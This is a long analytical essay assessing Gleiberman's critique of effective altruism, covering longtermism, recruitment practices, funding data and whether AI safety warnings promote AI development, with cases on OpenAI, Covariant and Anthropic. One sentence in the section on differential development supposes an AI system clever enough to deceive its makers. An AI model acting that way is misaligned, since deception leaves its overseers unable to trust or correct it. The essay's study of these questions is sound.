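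Dickens also gives an example that greatly overstates the importance of stagnation, even on the total view. In it, humanity is equally likely to die out, stay on Earth or fill the galaxy, and a settled galaxy holds a trillion times as many happy lives as Earth. Dickens says that ruling out "stay on Earth" would then be a trillion times better than ruling out extinction. This is true only if humanity, once saved from extinction, always stays on Earth. If it settles the galaxy half the time, as the equal odds suggest, ruling out either bad outcome is worth about the same.

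More recently, the Forum post *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* has argued for the idea directly, on the grounds that only advanced AI may be able to deliver radical life extension, great material abundance and interstellar travel. So the idea circulated in the movement and some people in it believed it, but a few quotations can't show how common the belief was.

### Preventing extinction without the stars

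The simplest reason to prevent human extinction is that it would kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves eighty million lives on average. That is about as many people as die worldwide from all causes in fifteen months, at the rate of 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom gives in his 2026 paper. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each person then alive, which put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that anyone who cared only about existing people should consider preventing extinction very important, but should not let it override everything else.

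People also commonly think they owe something to their descendants, and many feel a duty to the past as well. Earlier generations built up medicine, languages and laws on the understanding that somebody would carry them on. Much present work would lose its point without successors, such as research on a disease that nobody expects to cure for fifty years. Reasons like these, which Ord uses alongside more utilitarian ones in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, don't require anyone to leave Earth or become posthuman.

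Even the argument from numbers does not depend on settling space. If ten billion people lived on Earth at any one time, each for eighty years, and humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, about 125 trillion people would live in that period. MacAskill argues from a future of this size as well as from larger ones. His argument still requires the premise that it is good for those people to exist. Dickens acknowledges that, for anyone who rejects that premise, an existential catastrophe is still bad but no longer matters *overwhelmingly* more than the problems of people alive today. Whether a charity accepts the premise therefore affects how it divides its money.

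Torres objects that Bostrom built transhumanism and space settlement into the concept of existential risk by counting every failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Effective altruists have replied on the Forum that Ord fixed this problem. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves open what that potential is for. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long period, which he calls the Long Reflection, working out what to do. Supporters of the idea would hold off on radical enhancement and large-scale settlement until that period is over. If people then chose to stay human and stay on Earth, Ord's definition would count that as one way of using their potential, not as a catastrophe.

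This is a good reply because it removes the absurd result that a contented humanity has failed by definition. But a generation that permanently ruled out superhuman AI before the reflection would still have destroyed an option, and so perhaps some of humanity's potential. Somebody would also have to judge when people had reflected enough for their choice to stand, and the values that Torres objects to could easily influence that judgment.

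### What changes when technological maturity goes

An engineered virus that kills everyone is just as bad for the people it kills whether or not one believes that humanity ought to reach technological maturity. The same is true of a nuclear war, or an AI system that wipes out its makers. Laboratory rules and tests of AI systems are also just as useful without that belief.

Stagnation looks completely different. Dickens describes a world that might result if present trends continued, with ten billion people, no poverty, everybody wealthy by today's standards and somewhat happier, and nobody on other planets. Dickens's most serious complaint about this world is that wild animals would still suffer. If it lasted forever, it would be a crunch in Bostrom's terms, but on most other views of what matters, ending poverty permanently would be the greatest achievement in history.

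A permanent ban on superhuman AI is no longer a catastrophe by definition, but a trade-off in which people lose whatever cures and comforts the technology could have brought and avoid its dangers. One remaining argument for eventually building it is that advanced AI might help protect people from other threats to their survival. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* includes this argument among its more futuristic ones. People can accept the argument without holding transhumanist values, but they would need evidence that AI will remove more danger than it adds.

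Bostrom's 2026 paper concludes that leaving out trillions of future lives weakens the case for patience about AI. He considers only people who exist now, and sets aside future generations, digital minds and everything else he calls "arcane". People have about forty years left on average, and he assumes that a superintelligence that did what its makers intended could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody instead, launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

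The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting exposes people to a roughly 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it arrives, so waiting is worthwhile only while another year lowers the risk enough to make up for that. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is about eight months. In both cases the launch goes ahead with a risk of nearly 19 per cent that everybody dies. Under the 2003 argument that risk is far too high, and it ought to be worth waiting a very long time to reduce it.

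In Bostrom's more realistic versions of the model, people who would refuse to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more should wait longer, while the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he advises moving quickly until it exists and then pausing briefly, often for months or a few years. He worries that a badly run pause could become a permanent ban.

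The result doesn't depend on distant galaxies, but it depends heavily on those 1,400 years, and a cure for ageing is one of the oldest transhumanist hopes. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. If it added none and made life no better, no risk would be acceptable. Transhumanists who hope for a good distant future have reason to be patient, but the hope of living to see it gives them a reason to hurry. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed.

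The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of his greatest influences, called the paper's position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom doesn't fully stand behind it either. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the website LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but put that off to keep the text short, and warned in his introduction to the post that he might never do it. So the paper isn't a change of mind about the 2003 argument, but it does support Gleiberman's remark that people were mistaken when they took Bostrom's warnings for opposition to building the technology.

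### Making the future good as well as long

Some longtermists have recently moved their attention from whether humanity survives to how well it does afterwards. *Better Futures*, an essay series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be on average if humanity does avoid it. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving world would on average be a tenth as good as it could be, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise that only to 10 per cent, while making the surviving world as good as it could be would raise it to 80. MacAskill thinks the real situation is something like this, so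 there is more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely, although improving it may be much harder.

A related Forethought paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, discusses the old maxim that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. The maxim would be right if nearly every possible future were either superb or almost worthless, because survival would then account for most of the difference between them. The paper rejects three arguments that futures divide this way, including that a surviving society will almost inevitably reach a near-best future and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than most others.

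This work makes the question of values harder to avoid for Gleiberman's critics and supporters alike. People can agree to prevent extinction even if they disagree about everything that should happen next, but agreeing to make the future ten times better requires some shared idea of what "better" means. Longtermists differ widely on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues for distinguishing extinction and lost potential from futures that contain suffering on a cosmic scale, which would be worse than extinction under many value systems. Dickens makes a similar point about settlers who take wild animals with them to other planets. On that view, it could be a disaster if humanity reached technological maturity and spread across the galaxy.

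## The claim that the movement tells newcomers one thing and members another

People can donate malaria nets without having an opinion about settling the galaxy. In her companion paper, Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders took advantage of this by presenting it to the public as a campaign against poverty and discussing their interest in AI and extinction only with people who had already joined.

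### How Gleiberman studied the movement

Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without taking part herself. She collected over 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them. Her sources included more than 233 organisations and the personal sites of about 90 prominent members. Three discussion sites supplied 1,197 of the texts: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. She also used web archives to see how organisations had changed their websites, and followed grants from funders to recipients.

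She interviewed nobody, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on how to talk to outsiders and she expected them to be franker among themselves. She was probably right, but without interviews she couldn't ask anyone what they had meant by a remark, or ask new members what they had understood when they joined.

She found texts with a search engine and by following links between them. She gave priority to posts by leaders and committed members, posts that moderators recommended, and posts about recruitment and communication. This method is a good way to find out whether leading members discussed how to present the movement, and they did. It can't show how common such discussions were, because she chose texts partly for that topic. She also doesn't report how many of the 4,836 texts support her account and how many go against it.

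### Two meanings for the same words

"Strategic ambiguity" means deliberately using words that different audiences will understand differently. Gleiberman's main examples are words such as "good", which appeal to everybody because each listener supplies the meaning. A 1939 study of propaganda called these "glittering generalities". Gleiberman says that when effective altruists talk about doing the most good, a newcomer thinks of sick children while a committed member thinks of AI.

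She reads much of the movement's vocabulary this way. Impartiality means caring about people however far away they live when it is explained to newcomers, but committed members take it to mean caring about people however far in the future they live. Evidence first means randomised trials, and later it can mean a rough guess at the chance of extinction multiplied by the number of lives at stake. The beneficiaries change too, as newcomers give up small luxuries to help poor strangers, while funders pay for committed members' degrees, assistants and retreats on the grounds that these people are protecting the future. Open Philanthropy granted about $22.8 million to buy and renovate Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for the movement's events.

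Impartiality is her weakest example. Anyone who thinks distance in space makes no moral difference has a reason to say the same about distance in time, so this looks more like one principle with two applications. Evidence is a much better example, because a trial can show that malaria nets don't work, but nobody can run a trial on extinction. GiveWell became known for recommending only proven charities, yet its co-founder Holden Karnofsky told its board in January 2013 that he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only path to doing the most good. Donors who had trusted GiveWell's standard of proof had good reason to be surprised.

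### The funnel

According to Gleiberman, the shared vocabulary lets people move from one cause to another without feeling they have changed their principles. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described recruitment as a funnel, a term from marketing. The large audience at the top has read an article or watched a talk. Some become followers, then participants who may pledge part of their income, then contributors who run local groups or go to conferences. A few reach the "core" and usually make the movement their career. Recruiters called the loss of people along the way "leakage".

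A church or a political party could draw the same funnel diagram. It would be harmless if the most involved members cared about the same causes that newcomers hear about, but here the causes change as people become more involved. According to a report on the movement's 2017 survey, newcomers relate best to poverty, and AI seems "more appealing with time and further exposure".

Gleiberman calls the series of small steps a "credibility bridge" and regards crossing it as closer to indoctrination than to learning. But every argument, good or bad, moves in small steps from something the listener already accepts. Telling indoctrination from persuasion requires checking whether each step is sound, but she says she left the content of the AI agenda for her larger study.

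### The strongest documents

MacAskill wrote in 2012 that people usually join because they care about the poor or about animals, and that once they meet the case for reducing existential risk they "often are convinced". One of the founders therefore knew about and approved of this pattern in the year the movement formally launched. The remark fits badly with how he presented himself in 2022 while promoting his book *What We Owe the Future*, when he said that the thought of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first, and that he had tried to write the case that "would have convinced me a decade ago". Both statements could be true, since people often respect an argument for years before they act on it. But a reader in 2022 would not have guessed that he was already listing existential risk among his organisations' causes a decade earlier. The 2012 remark, though, describes people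 hearing arguments and accepting them, and does not mention hiding anything.

An exchange on Felicifia in 2011 is much more damaging. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "utilitymonster", was talking to a high-school student about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours. The student had noticed that it always talked about lives saved and never mentioned other things to donate to. Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should speak of saving lives in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Utilitymonster added that it could direct resources to reducing existential risk if an excellent opportunity came up later. One forum comment can't show that the organisation had agreed to tell the public and its members different things, but utilitymonster was approving of a practice the student had already noticed.

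Other influential people gave similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it got people involved in "the actual plot", and in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". Scott Alexander, whose blog *Slate Star Codex* was popular with effective altruists, wrote in 2015 that even people like him who supported AI charities agreed on being "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising group put the long-term future first, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

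These remarks show that several leading members wanted to put poverty first for tactical reasons, but they don't establish fraud. Nothing in Gleiberman's paper suggests that donations for malaria nets went to anything else.

### Hidden in plain sight

All of these remarks were public. Utilitymonster wrote on an open forum and Alexander on a popular blog, and GiveWell published a recording of the board meeting. Since Gleiberman says the agenda was in plain sight, her complaint must be about emphasis, or what people came across without looking for it. That complaint can still be serious. Customers have a right to be annoyed if a gym advertises its swimming pool but mentions its two-year contract only on the ninth page of its website, even though the contract wasn't hidden.

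Misleading emphasis is harder to prove than secrecy, which a single document can establish. A researcher would have to collect what newcomers read in each year and measure how much of it was about AI. Gleiberman instead gives examples, some of which count against the claim. The final chapter of Peter Singer's popular introduction, *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), discusses existential risk and the case for friendly AI in some depth, although Singer tells readers "never mind" if such discussions lead in strange directions.

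Later introductions to the movement emphasised AI heavily. Members complained on the EA Forum that between late 2017 and early 2021 the movement's main website had at least three articles on AI and the long-term future but none on global poverty. They also complained that AI took up almost half the pages about causes in an edition of the official handbook. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism apologised for several mistakes of this kind. People who wanted to keep AI away from newcomers would probably not have made these mistakes. Gleiberman places the broad outreach about poverty in 2013–2016 and says that leaders endorsed AI more openly from about 2016 or 2017, so her charge fits the early years much better than the later ones.

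She also doesn't test the most obvious rival explanation, that people changed their minds. Her early documents refute the popular story that effective altruists ignored AI until Silicon Valley money arrived, but they don't show which cause each leader considered most important at the time. Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, is a difficult case for her because he seems to have changed his mind in public. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. By 2016 he had made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 he described his new outlook as "very far from where I expected to end up".

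### Is the ambiguity part of the question?

A commenter on the EA Forum answered Gleiberman that the ambiguity is inherent in asking how to do the most good. Someone who thinks that nobody can reliably influence the far future may arrive at malaria nets, while someone who thinks that people can, and that the best way is to prevent extinction, may arrive at AI safety. This is a fair defence of the definition, since both answers fit it, but it doesn't explain why a speaker who believes that AI is the answer chooses to talk only about malaria.

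*Buying Good*, another contribution to the Forum, argues that "effective" is so loosely defined that people can justify almost any cause with it, and that this allowed the movement's ideology to drift. This is an alternative to Gleiberman's explanation, because drift doesn't require planning. But the documents from 2011 and 2012 show that some leaders were already interested in the causes the movement later drifted towards.

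The essayist Freddie deBoer called effective altruism a "shell game" for a related reason. He argued that wanting to do good effectively is commendable but not special to the movement, while its special concerns, such as AI, aren't commendable. In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander answers that hardly anybody does the commendable part, which means giving away a fixed share of their income, comparing charities as seriously as an investor compares stocks, and acting on the result. He thinks anyone who seriously compares charities will feel tempted to support work on existential risk, because it comes out ahead under many assumptions. He describes people who spend ten hours on a spreadsheet trying to choose between a malaria charity and one that works on existential risk, give up, and donate to both.

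If Alexander is right, people can sincerely recommend malaria nets while worrying about AI, and newcomers can come to worry about AI without anybody steering them. He is awkwardly placed to argue this, though, because he had advised being quiet about AI in public. A day before he answered deBoer, Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) defended the movement by citing the hundreds of thousands of lives it had saved. Eli Lifland objected on the Forum that most leaders and highly engaged members probably consider catastrophic risks more important, so the post didn't show that the movement had done good overall. Alexander then admitted a mistake, and Lifland said this dealt with some of his criticism.

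### Complaints from inside

Effective altruists made Gleiberman's complaint before she did, and she quotes them at length. Brennan, who defends the movement against other charges, told members in 2017 to say plainly which cause they thought best, and complained that some people who donated only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions full of examples about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who leads a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the core cared most about the far future. But he was uneasy that the public material differed from what the core believed, and wrote that, with some exaggeration, it resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

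A guide for organisers of local groups now recommends mentioning the less familiar causes early, so that nobody feels they have fallen for a "bait and switch". *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises the more general habit of saying something weaker than one believes to try to shift the range of views the public will accept.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo has examined whether the movement's moral outlook encourages this. A moral view is "esoteric", roughly, if it gives its followers reasons not to teach or apply it openly. Sebo (2024) calls it an empirical question whether effective altruism is esoteric, and hypothesizes that it partly is, because people who want to do the most good have to use that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. Somebody who judges actions only by their results can object to a tactful silence only with evidence that it backfires, such as the members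 who felt tricked.

### Where the money went

If work on poverty were only a front, funders would spend about as much on it as good publicity costs and put the rest into AI. In an honest coalition of people with different priorities, poverty would keep a large share of the funding for as long as many of them cared about it. Outsiders can check this because the main funders publish many of their grants, and *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) combines them on a single website.

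*Historical EA funding data* (2022) counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which about 63 per cent, or $1.6 billion, went to global health. That would be a very large sum to spend on a public front. The percentage slightly overstates global health's share, because the tally leaves out areas such as criminal justice reform, which received about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money. The tally also includes gifts from GiveWell's ordinary donors, the people a successful front would attract. Open Philanthropy's own grants are a better test, since its staff could have spent the money on AI instead. *EA is more than longtermism* found that global health was still Open Philanthropy's largest area from January 2021 onwards, with AI a closer second than before.

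A later update, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), first reported that total funding had been falling since 2022 and that funding for AI was displacing funding for global health, but its compiler withdrew some of these conclusions after readers supplied missing grants. One reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9 per cent for global health and by 13 per cent for longtermism and existential risk. 2022 was an unusual year because FTX gave heavily to longtermist projects before it collapsed, so the 13 per cent fall doesn't show that funders were losing interest in AI.

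The latest estimate, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, is that about 50 per cent of the money goes to global health, 10 per cent to animal welfare and 30 per cent to reducing catastrophic risks, up from about 20 per cent in 2024. The estimate is rough and lacks good figures for several funders, including an AI safety fund, so the true share for catastrophic risks may be higher. The split also varies widely between funders. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes some of Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI in 2025.

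The recent shift is fast and in the direction Gleiberman would expect. But she also says that the founders and core leaders considered poverty relief merely a first step in converting recruits, which is hard to believe of a movement that still spends half its money on global health. She might answer that the movement spends this money to gain a good reputation, and some members did suggest donating to GiveWell's charities to avoid criticism. Her best-placed source is Oliver Habryka, a manager of one of the movement's grant funds, who wrote in 2021 that his main reason for not putting everything into longtermism was that it would violate "implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman summarises this as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement, but Habryka's stated reason was keeping a promise, which is a different motive from protecting a reputation.

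Committed members' jobs support Gleiberman's claim better than the movement's budget does. Around 2020, about 18 per cent of the most engaged members worked on AI and 6 per cent on global poverty, although global health received 44 per cent of the funding. Someone who joined because of malaria nets and started going to conferences would have met about three people working on AI for every one working on poverty.

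### What members think

In 2015 members clearly favoured global poverty over every other cause, and it still had the highest average rating in 2020, according to *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*. By 2024 AI had caught up. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses and found that 35 per cent of members called AI risks a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. Asked how they would divide the movement's resources, less engaged members would give 46 per cent to causes that help people in the near term and 30 per cent to longtermist causes. Highly engaged members would give 30 per cent to near-term causes and 39 per cent to longtermist ones.

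A disguise would produce a gap like this, but so would honest persuasion. The gap could also appear without anyone changing their mind, since people who care about AI might stay for the conversation, while people who care about poverty could set up a monthly donation and have no reason to come back. Gleiberman notes that many who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018. The size of the gap is more informative than its existence, because it would be strange for committed members who shared a single hidden agenda to want to spend 61 per cent of the resources on something else. Members in general were also mildly sceptical that most of the future's value lies in digital minds, one of the most distinctively transhumanist ideas in the survey.

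Some members do move towards longtermism after joining. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* found that 42 per cent of members had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. So about 23 per cent of all members had moved towards longtermism, while 58 per cent had not changed cause.

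If recruiters had used poverty as bait, many of the people who later moved to other causes should feel cheated. Some do, but another member whom Gleiberman quotes came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that 57 per cent of respondents would probably have got involved even if the movement had not worked on the causes that interested them most at the time, while 32 per cent probably would not have. The second group would have the most reason to complain about a switch, although some of them may have come for AI. Surveys like these also miss most of the people who felt tricked and left.

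Between 2022 and 2024, members came to rate AI more highly, while their average agreement that the long-term future matters most fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People who agree with longtermism still tend to rate AI higher, but if members were learning to care about AI mainly by absorbing longtermism, the two should have risen together. It seems likelier that many of them watched AI improve after ChatGPT came out and began to worry about what it could do within their own lifetimes. Alexander had argued in 2022 that the movement should talk about the danger in those terms, because AI "might kill you and everyone you know".

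Gleiberman thinks the choice between "longtermism" and "existential risk" is only about messaging, since both lead to the same activities. She quotes MacAskill's reply to Alexander, in which he recommended promoting "a diversity of memes that we believe" and seeing which ones caught on. Like utilitymonster eleven years earlier, MacAskill wanted to fit the message to the audience, but by then existential risk was one of the messages for the public.

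## Inoculation: whether warning about a technology helps to promote it

MacAskill and Alexander were discussing which warnings would persuade the public. In a draft chapter, Gleiberman claims that telling people AI might kill them also makes AI easier to build. She calls this inoculation, a term she takes from the Canadian communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who took it from the French critic Roland Barthes.

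### Margarine and the army

In *Mythologies*, a collection of essays from the 1950s, Barthes describes an advertising campaign for Astra margarine. It starts with outrage at the idea of a mousse made with margarine, then shows that margarine is delicious and cheap, and concludes that the prejudice had been costing people money. Barthes found the same pattern in stories about the army, such as *From Here to Eternity*, which shows harsh officers and unfair discipline but still leaves the army looking magnificent. The public gets a small dose of criticism and becomes resistant to a bigger one. Barthes writes that "a little 'confessed' evil" spares people from acknowledging "a lot of hidden evil".

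Later in the book he specifies that the institution admits an accidental evil and hides one that is part of its nature. Generals who admit that some sergeants are cruel, for example, can avoid discussing whether the army should be fighting the war.

Mosco applied Barthes's ideas to technology. *From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002) collects promises that people made about the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television. In 1858 a British ambassador toasted the telegraph as a promoter of peace throughout the world, and about a century later a Washington think tank recommended cable television as a cure for urban riots. Each generation had forgotten the previous one's promises. *From the myth of cyberspace to the political economy of computer communication* (Mosco, 2005) adds that such myths conceal the politics of a technology, such as who owns it and who profits. *Myth and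 Cyberspace* (2014), a reader's notes on Mosco's 2004 book, summarises inoculation as admitting "a little evil" to protect a myth from greater attack. According to the blog post *Mosco and Myth* (2021), by 2017 he was also calling the singularity a myth, in which technology is "powerful, benign, and irresistible".

Warnings about AI fit this pattern badly in one respect, because the AI companies admit to something far worse than Astra's confession that some people look down on margarine. They say their product might kill everybody. It is hard to think of a larger evil they could be hiding, and the ones critics say they hide, such as biased software, lost jobs and concentrated power, are all smaller.

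Barthes's distinction between accidental and essential evils supports Gleiberman's argument. The companies describe extinction as an accident that happens if somebody builds the machine badly. They can admit this danger without discussing whether anyone should build the machine, or who gets to decide. A future catastrophe also seems easy to admit because it has no victims yet. Whether a warning is inoculation therefore depends on whether it leads people away from the question of building the machine at all, not on how large a danger it admits.

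### "It will happen"

On Gleiberman's account, warnings about a technology lead people away from opposing it, through four moves. The speaker admits that the technology could be catastrophic, says that it is coming whatever anyone does, concludes that people can choose only between a safe version and an unsafe one, and offers to build or fund the safe one.

The claim that superintelligent AI is inevitable is central to the inoculation argument. Gleiberman quotes Bostrom, who said in 2018 that unless some cataclysm destroys humanity first, "it will happen", and that the question is how to make the conditions as favourable as possible. She points out that this contradicts his view that never reaching technological maturity would be a catastrophe, since nobody needs to warn people against failing to do something inevitable. His exception for a cataclysm doesn't fully resolve the contradiction,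 because people might also decide not to build superintelligent AI.

"AI is inevitable" can mean that no single company can prevent it by abstaining, because its rivals will carry on. It can also mean that nobody can prevent it, even if every government tries. The first claim is plausible, but it doesn't support the second. If ten companies each reason that quitting would change nothing, all ten continue and AI gets built, even though a rule binding all ten could have stopped it. Fishing fleets overfish by the same reasoning, and governments sometimes stop them with quotas. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. A ban on AI would be harder to keep, though not impossible, because AI is far more profitable than cloning.

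Gleiberman also reports a more practical argument, that a ban would stop well-intentioned developers while malicious ones continued in secret. The strength of this argument depends on how easily developers can hide their work. The most advanced AI currently needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but methods that needed less computing power would make hiding easier.

Other scholars have studied where the sense of certainty comes from. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analyse public statements by influential figures and treat AI as a political concept that mobilises people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes promises set too far in the future for anyone to check now, which keep investors interested longer than ordinary hype would. On this account, venture capitalists who back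 AI safety or space colonisation can also present an extreme gamble as a duty to humanity. The description fits promises about settling the galaxy, but it fits AI less well than it did, because anyone can now check whether a system writes working software or proves a theorem.

### Building things in the right order

Instead of a ban, effective altruists have usually favored differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in 2002. If every technology will arrive eventually, people can mainly influence the order in which they arrive. Someone who follows this approach would, for example, want a way to inspect an AI system's reasoning before anyone builds a system clever enough to deceive its makers.

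Suppose that dangerous AI would arrive in ten years and a reliable way of controlling it in fifteen. That leaves five years of danger. A research programme that brings the control method forward by four years and dangerous AI forward by one shortens the dangerous period to two years. A programme that brings the control method forward by one year and dangerous AI forward by four lengthens it to eight. The researchers in both programmes would call their work safety research. Nobody can measure these numbers in advance, and the people estimating them are usually the ones who want to do the research.

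Critics therefore read the principle as a licence to accelerate. Gleiberman says it appears to restrain technology, but in practice means developing whatever effective altruists consider beneficial, in an order they believe they know. She doesn't discuss one of the best examples for her argument, a 2017 technique for training AI on human preferences. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The technique was meant as a step towards AI that does what people want. Five years later OpenAI used a descendant of it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and was pleasant enough to use as a product.

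Much other safety work has no such commercial use. A test showing that a model can help someone make a weapon gives the model's owner a reason to delay selling it. So the good cop and the bad cop sometimes have the same goal, as Gleiberman says, but one has to examine each line of research to tell whether they do.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders reasoned almost exactly as Gleiberman describes. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email was private until Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made it public, so Altman probably meant what he wrote, although Musk was a possible donor. Gleiberman compares fear of AI to the "missile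 gap" of the Cold War, when Americans built missiles to catch up with a Soviet lead that did not exist. Google was a real rival, having bought DeepMind the year before, but fear of it still led to a second company racing to build AI.

Altman has said that the warnings about AI helped to promote it. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing a critic, but the tweet is better evidence for Gleiberman's argument than the grant she cites.

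The grant came in March 2017, about fifteen months after OpenAI's founding. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would give $10 million a year for three years in general support, and that Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, said most of OpenAI's work at the time was "on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". So the funder knew it was paying for more capable AI and thought this was worth doing to get a say in how OpenAI was run. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

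A blog post from that April, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), suggested that OpenAI benefited from the deal more through endorsement as a safety project than through money. By its count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

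Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have brought ChatGPT forward slightly but is unlikely to have caused it. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* calls it a misunderstanding that the grant helped bring OpenAI into existence, and describes Altman's attitude as "no worries if not". The grant was still a little over a fifth of OpenAI's donations, which OpenAI put at under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant. Without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would probably have had less money for two years and still attracted Microsoft.

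The board seat achieved less than the funder had hoped. The same commenter says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and urged the leadership to think about them, but that it is hard to tell what difference this made. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors used their formal power over the company to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to resign, and within five days Altman was back and Toner was leaving.

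OpenAI had made another safety promise that summer, to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a commenter points out that the computing power used to train AI had been growing about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be less than 0.1 per cent of its 2027 supply. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work within a year.

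### Covariant

Gleiberman's other detailed case is Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy spent $5.5 million to launch an AI safety centre there, with which he was affiliated, and in 2018 awarded him and a colleague $1,145,000. He also worked at OpenAI. She says he then co-founded Covariant in 2020 to make robots that pick goods in warehouses, where workers had been striking for better pay, and concludes that he was protecting employers rather than humanity.

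The dates don't support the idea that safety funding led to Covariant. Abbeel and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2017 to start the company, then called Embodied Intelligence, and presented it to the public as Covariant in 2020. The 2018 grant came after the company was founded. Abbeel had also been teaching robots for years before Open Philanthropy existed, including one that folded towels in 2010, so he would very likely have gone into business without the grants.

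Abbeel's case isn't an example of inoculation either, because nobody sold warehouse robots by warning about extinction. It does show that a funder who pays for a researcher's safety work has no control over what else that researcher does. Abbeel's later career is a better example of this than the robots. Amazon hired him in 2024 and put him in charge of research on its most advanced AI models in December 2025.

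### Anthropic

Gleiberman mentions Anthropic only in a footnote listing organisations that effective altruists have funded, but the company fits her four moves better than either of her examples. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic writes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and that it is building AI anyway, as "a calculated bet". It adds that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the field to others.

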